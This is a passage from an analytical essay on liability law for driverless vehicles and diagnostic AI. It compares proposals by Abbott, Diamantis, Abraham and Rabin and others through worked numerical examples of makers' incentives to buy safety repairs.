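*Automated Driving and Product Liability* (Smith, 2017) describes two main purposes of civil liability, compensation and safety. Compensation returns injured people, as nearly as money can, to the position they were in before. Liability promotes safety because a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) adds other purposes, including spreading losses. A taxi company can cover the cost of one injury by slightly raising many fares, while the same bill could ruin the injured cyclist. Redress is a further purpose, central to Lemann's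 defence of ordinary product law. On that view, a company owes the payment because it wronged someone, even if paying deters nobody.

No single rule has to serve all of these purposes. A public fund that paid accident victims out of general taxes would compensate them and spread the loss, but it would give carmakers no reason to be careful and would not hold anyone responsible for a wrong.

### What each rule gives a maker reason to do

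In a hypothetical example, human drivers cause $100,000 of harm per million miles and a driverless system causes $18,000. The system's maker could buy a repair that costs $3,000 per million miles and cuts the harm to $10,000. The repair is worth buying because it prevents $8,000 of harm.

| Rule | Maker's cost without the repair | Maker's cost with the repair | Does the maker buy it? | Harm that victims then bear |
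|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker owes nothing if it beats people | 0 | 3 | No | 18 |
| Maker pays for all harm | 18 | 13 | Yes | 0 |
| Ordinary product law, victims always prove the defect | 8 | 3 | Yes | 10 |
| Ordinary product law, victims prove it a quarter of the time | 2 | 3 | No | 16 |

If a maker owes nothing as long as its system causes less harm than human drivers, the maker saves 3 by skipping the repair. Without the repair, the system still causes 82% less harm than human drivers, so the rule gives the maker no reason to make it.

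Under ordinary product law, the maker pays only for harm that a feasible repair would have prevented, which is at most 8 of the 18. If victims win less than three eighths of the time, the maker expects to pay less than the repair's cost of 3 and skips the repair. This is more likely with learned systems because outsiders struggle to find their faults. The EU's new presumptions of defect should make it less likely.

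### Why the safer option can cost more

So far, making the maker pay for all the harm its system causes looks best, but human drivers don't pay for all of theirs, partly because the law requires them to carry so little insurance. Suppose human drivers cause 100 of harm per million miles and pay for 15, while the people they injure bear the rest. If the maker has to pay for all 18 of the harm its system causes, the system costs 3 more per million miles than a human driver, although it does less than a fifth of the harm. Some travellers will drive themselves because it is cheaper, and each million miles they drive adds 82 of harm.

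The repair would remove the problem in this example, because 3 + 10 = 13, which is less than 15. But the maker may have to decide whether to launch before it has found the repair. And if human drivers paid for only 12 of their 100, even the repaired system would be more expensive.

Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, warned that lawsuits could keep safer cars off the road. They cited a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which the main cause was the driver in 5,096 and the vehicle in 130. Once no one is driving, most of the blame for the remaining crashes falls on the manufacturer, a change Smith describes as "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". If carmakers now pay in proportion to those causes, they pay for about 2.4 of every 100 units of harm. With the driverless system they could pay for up to 18, more than seven times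 as much, although total harm has fallen by 82%. Causes are only a rough guide to payments, since people also sue carmakers for failing to protect them in crashes that a driver caused.

Marchant and Lindor expected carmakers to do badly when courts compare a design with a feasible alternative. After a crash, the victim's expert can almost always describe a small change that would have prevented it, and the cost of that change looks trivial beside a death. They also point to research on "betrayal aversion", the strong anger people feel when a safety device causes an injury, even if the device reduces injuries overall. As a precedent for protecting manufacturers, they cite Congress's decision in 1986 to limit lawsuits over childhood vaccines because it feared that liability would drive suppliers out of business. But they acknowledge that such protection gives companies less reason to make small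 safety improvements, such as the repair in the example.

The forecast has not held up well so far. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026), a transport newsletter article, cites Smith's observation that in 1993 experts expected adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless the law limited lawsuits. Carmakers then sold it for 25 years without such limits. Waymo has likewise covered 271 million miles under ordinary liability law. However, Waymo belongs to one of the richest companies in the world, and nobody can count the smaller firms that never started because they feared being sued.

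Smith concluded in 2017, from deliberately rough estimates, that American product law was probably compatible with automated driving. Smith argues that a company can build a large liability bill into its prices if it can predict the bill, but that a company that can't may delay its product or overcharge for it. Selling rides instead of cars helps with both large and unpredictable bills, because the customer doesn't face a high purchase price and the company can adjust its fares as claims come in.

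### Abbott's "reasonable computer"

Abbott begins by noting that an employer usually pays for an employee's accident only if the employee was careless, whereas the maker of a machine doing the same job can be strictly liable. A business therefore has a reason to prefer the employee, even when the machine is safer.

Abbott would remove that reason by judging the machine as if it were a person. Once a maker proves that its system is safer than people on average, the injured person would have to show that the machine did something a reasonable person would not have done. For example, if an unmanned crane drops a steel frame in the wrong place, the court would compare it with a careful operator. If a crane topples over because of a structural flaw, strict liability would still apply, because a human operator could not have replaced the structure. In either case, the companies that made and sold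 the machine would pay the damages. A maker would lose the lighter rule if its safety claim proved false. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death every 200 million miles and victims show that the real figure is one every 50 million.

Abbott defends the weaker incentive with a calculation. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a computer causes one per billion, and each drives 10 billion miles, there are 100 + 10 = 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer reduces this to 101, but replacing the human drivers with the original computer reduces it to 20. Giving up some improvement in the machine can therefore be worthwhile if it gets more people to use it.

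The argument is strongest while people still do most of the driving. In the repair example, if driverless systems cover 10% of all miles, the repair prevents about as much harm as moving one more percentage point of miles from people to machines. If they cover half, it prevents about as much as moving five points. A rule designed to speed up adoption should therefore expire at some point, and Abbott proposes that computers should eventually have to perform as well as other computers.

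The rule can also hold makers liable for a system's characteristic weaknesses. Abbott imagines a car that is safer than people overall but worse in the rain. The lighter rule would still apply to its maker, but the maker would probably lose cases about crashes in the rain, because a careful person would have avoided those crashes. A driverless taxi that drives past a stopped school bus would fail the same test.

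If the maker is liable only for crashes that a careful person would have avoided, it has too little reason to prevent the others, where the machine's faster reactions could save the most people. Suppose a careful person would also have caused 12 of the system's 18 units of harm, so the maker pays for only 6. If the repair costs 3 and prevents 2 of those 6 units and 6 of the other 12, it saves the maker only 2, so the maker skips it. Victims of the crashes that a careful person would also have had would get nothing. If Waymo is right that an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica too, her claim would fail unless she could show that a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly.

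Abbott's more radical proposal is that once machines are safer and practical to use, a human driver would have to do as well as a machine. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, and a reasonable driver could not have stopped in time. The driver is not liable under current law, but would be under Abbott's rule if an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet. The law already treats below-average people this way, though it may seem harsh. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a defendant to the standard of ordinary prudence, although his lawyers argued that he lacked normal intelligence.

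The rule would not apply if a machine was unavailable or far too expensive, or if the law required a human. People would also be judged against what the machine would have done in the same situation, so a driver who skids on black ice would not be liable if an automated car would have skidded too.

In the repair example, this would make human drivers liable for most of the 82 units of harm that the machine would have avoided. The machine would then be much cheaper than a human driver, even if its maker paid for all 18. Raising human drivers' liability therefore corrects the same distortion as lowering the maker's, without removing the maker's reason to buy the repair. However, drivers can pay only what they have or what their insurance covers, so the low insurance requirements that help create the distortion would also weaken this remedy.

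### Diamantis's combined injury rate

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that comparing an algorithm with people sets too low a standard, while many fields have too few algorithms to compare with each other. Diamantis therefore proposes that an algorithm be considered negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all the humans and machines doing the same activity.

Suppose people drive half of all miles and cause harm of 100 per million miles, while two makers' systems each drive a quarter, at 10 and 30. The combined rate is

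0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 60

Both makers are below 60, so neither is negligent, although one causes three times as much harm as the other. If people stop driving and the makers split the miles equally, the combined rate is 20 and the worse maker is negligent. The rule's best feature is that the standard becomes stricter as machines replace people, without a new law or ruling.

But the incentive is all or nothing. In the repair example, the maker at 18 owes nothing when the bar is 60, so it skips the repair. If the bar falls to 15, the maker owes 18 without the repair and pays only for the repair if it makes it. It would then pay even 12 for a repair that prevents 8 in harm. And if a single company does all the driving, its own rate is the combined rate, so it can never be negligent.

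Diamantis holds that the rule would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. Whether it would depends on what each algorithm replaces. With the bar at 60, a system that causes harm of 70 would be negligent, although it would reduce harm if it replaced people who cause 100. The maker whose system causes 30 would not be negligent, although harm would rise if it took customers from the maker whose system causes 10.

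The rule would also leave some victims with no claim. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024), Diamantis agreed that a company would owe nothing when its car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that its accident rate was below the baseline. People still do nearly all the driving, so today's baseline would be close to the human rate, and Waymo would owe nothing for any of its 182 injury crashes, whatever their cause. Someone hit by one of its taxis could not sue, even if they could have sued a careless human driver for the same crash.

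For a system with a crash rate closer to the human benchmark, the choice of benchmark would decide every claim. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles falls to about 2.56 without its correction for unreported crashes. A system with a rate of 3 would therefore be negligent under the uncorrected benchmark but not under the corrected one. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, discuss the difficulty of finding a comparable human baseline. They also warn against shifting risk onto other people, even if total risk falls. The residents with unusual wheelchairs in the earlier example, whose risk rose in this way, would have no claim under Diamantis's rule.

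### Making the company pay for every injury

The opposite approach is enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the injuries its activity causes without anyone having to prove fault. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, gives the two traditional arguments for it. A company can spread losses better than its victims can, and it is usually better placed to prevent them.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose a national fund to compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. The makers of these vehicles would pay into the fund once a quarter of American vehicles were highly automated. Injured people would not have to prove a defect. The fund would replace lawsuits over these injuries, and payments for pain and suffering would follow a fixed schedule.

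Abraham and Rabin think the idea of a defect will become too hard to apply as cars begin to run on complex software that keeps learning. They also reject a proposal by Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, to protect makers from design claims if tests show their cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. They observe that courts have never judged a design by comparing it with an obsolete one, and that a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if it makes the saw twice as safe as a saw without one.

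Such a fund gives a maker the right incentive only if its contribution depends on the injuries its own cars cause. Suppose ten equal makers each cause harm of 18 and share the total by sales. If one of them buys the repair for 3, the total falls by 8 but its own contribution falls by only 0.8, so it will not buy the repair.

Enterprise liability also makes the safer car more expensive, and Abraham and Rabin suggest government subsidies to offset the increase. A fixed subsidy would work in the repair example. If the government paid 5 per million miles, the unrepaired system would cost 13 and the repaired one 8, against 15 for the human driver. The repair would still save the maker 5. A Cato Institute article instead proposes making all carmakers pay for accidents, including those that make conventional cars. The price of a conventional car would then reflect the full 100, so the automated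 car would be cheaper without public money.

Jotwell's main doubt is about which injuries count. Rain, road design and signals from other vehicles all contribute to crashes, so someone has to decide when an injury arises from the automated car. Abraham and Rabin would exclude a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car, or a cyclist who rides into the back of one that is stopping properly. These cases may be more common than they expect. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and the driverless car is usually the one hit. If Waymo paid for all of these, it would be paying for the mistakes of human drivers, who would have even less reason to be careful.

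Ryan Calo, who writes about law and technology, raised a different objection in *Commuting to Mars* (2019). The plan assumes that people will own and insure automated cars, which is why it leaves out damage to property. Calo expected companies and cities to run fleets instead, and warned against a single federal scheme that would stop states from experimenting. In the 1990s the US transport department wrongly expected automated cars to rely on intelligence built into the roads. Calo's prediction about fleets has been right so far, at least for Waymo.

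For fleets, the newsletter Changing Lanes proposes a simpler rule, under which a state would refuse a permit to any company that did not accept full liability for incidents while its system was driving. The injured person would deal with one defendant, which could recover money from its suppliers later. Changing Lanes argues that the rule would also sort good companies from bad ones, because only a company that trusts its system would agree to it. Waymo already acts as the legal operator wherever it runs. Mercedes appeared to accept liability for its Drive Pilot system in 2022, but its American subscription terms leave the driver responsible and limit the company's own liability. No jurisdiction had adopted such a permit condition by the spring of 2026.

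The sorting works only if the company can pay for the injuries its system causes. A firm with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million by promising to pay for $200 million of injuries, so it can accept the condition even with a bad system. A state would also have to require insurance, and the insurer would then judge the system. Even full liability would not deal with every danger. Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane violations injured nobody, so the company would have owed nothing under any rule about paying for injuries.

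### Sharing liability with the person who uses the advice

Unlike a driverless taxi, diagnostic software has a user, the doctor, who could share the blame. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model such cases mathematically. In their model, a maker chooses an algorithm's accuracy and price. A user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to spend judging what is at stake, such as whether this patient would benefit from treatment. A wrong decision may harm a third person.

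If users know how accurate the algorithm is, the best rule in the model is to make them pay for all the harm. The maker still profits from improving the algorithm, because a hospital that pays for every mistake will pay more for software that makes fewer.

That breaks down when users overestimate the software. Suppose each mistake costs 100, the software is wrong for 10% of patients, and the maker could halve this for 3 per patient. The improvement prevents harm worth 5. But if the hospital believes that the software is wrong for only 1% of patients, it will pay at most 1 extra for any improvement, and the maker does nothing. Now let the maker bear a share *s* of the harm. Improving the software saves the maker 5*s*, and the hospital will pay up to 1 − *s* extra, so the maker gains

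5*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 4*s*

This is more than 3 once the maker's share exceeds one half. In the full model, the maker sometimes makes the software too accurate instead, and increasing the maker's share does not always help.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, used an earlier version of the model and found that users stop exercising their own judgment when the maker pays for all harm. A negligence rule that required the maker to reach a set level of quality generally gave the best result, but to apply it, a court or regulator would have to know what quality to require.

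These results come from a model of hypothetical users, whereas the real clinicians described earlier trusted AI advice too little as well as too much. Any shift of liability towards makers based on this model should therefore require evidence that the users in question trust the software too much. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different approaches for different kinds of AI harm, and think the availability of insurance should inform how much liability is reasonable.

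### Disputes about facts and disputes about purpose

Better data would narrow some of these disagreements. The case for lighter liability rests on the claim that human drivers pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, and insurers' records could show how large that part is. If drivers paid for 60 of their 100, a maker could pay for all 18 and still pay far less. Claims records could also show how often victims of software faults prove a defect. If they usually succeed, ordinary product law already gives makers a good reason to pay for repairs, but if they rarely do, the case for presumptions or enterprise liability is stronger.

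Other disagreements concern what injured people are owed, and crash statistics can't settle them. Abbott is surely right that most consumers would rather avoid an injury than have better odds of compensation for one, but they don't always have to choose. In the repair example, a maker that pays for all harm buys the repair and compensates everyone for a total of 1.3 cents a mile. Consumers face the choice only if a cost of that size would keep many people driving themselves.

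A liability rule can also separate the incentive to prevent crashes from the compensation of victims. Obidzinski and Oytana mention a 2020 model by Steven Shavell in which the party responsible for a crash pays damages to the state. Victims would then need compensation from elsewhere, such as their own insurance or, as with automated vehicles in Britain, an insurer that must pay without proof of fault.

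Suppose a driverless taxi drives into a closed lane and kills a construction worker. Diamantis's answer is acceptable if liability exists only to reduce accidents, because the fleet has probably spared other people. But if liability exists to redress wrongs, the company owes the worker's family something, however many people its cars have spared.

Enterprise liability does not fully satisfy that second view either. Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay the family promptly, but no court would examine whether the company knew about the fault and kept its cars running. A legislature could address this by letting the fund pay for every injury and still allowing a lawsuit when the family had evidence that the company knew.
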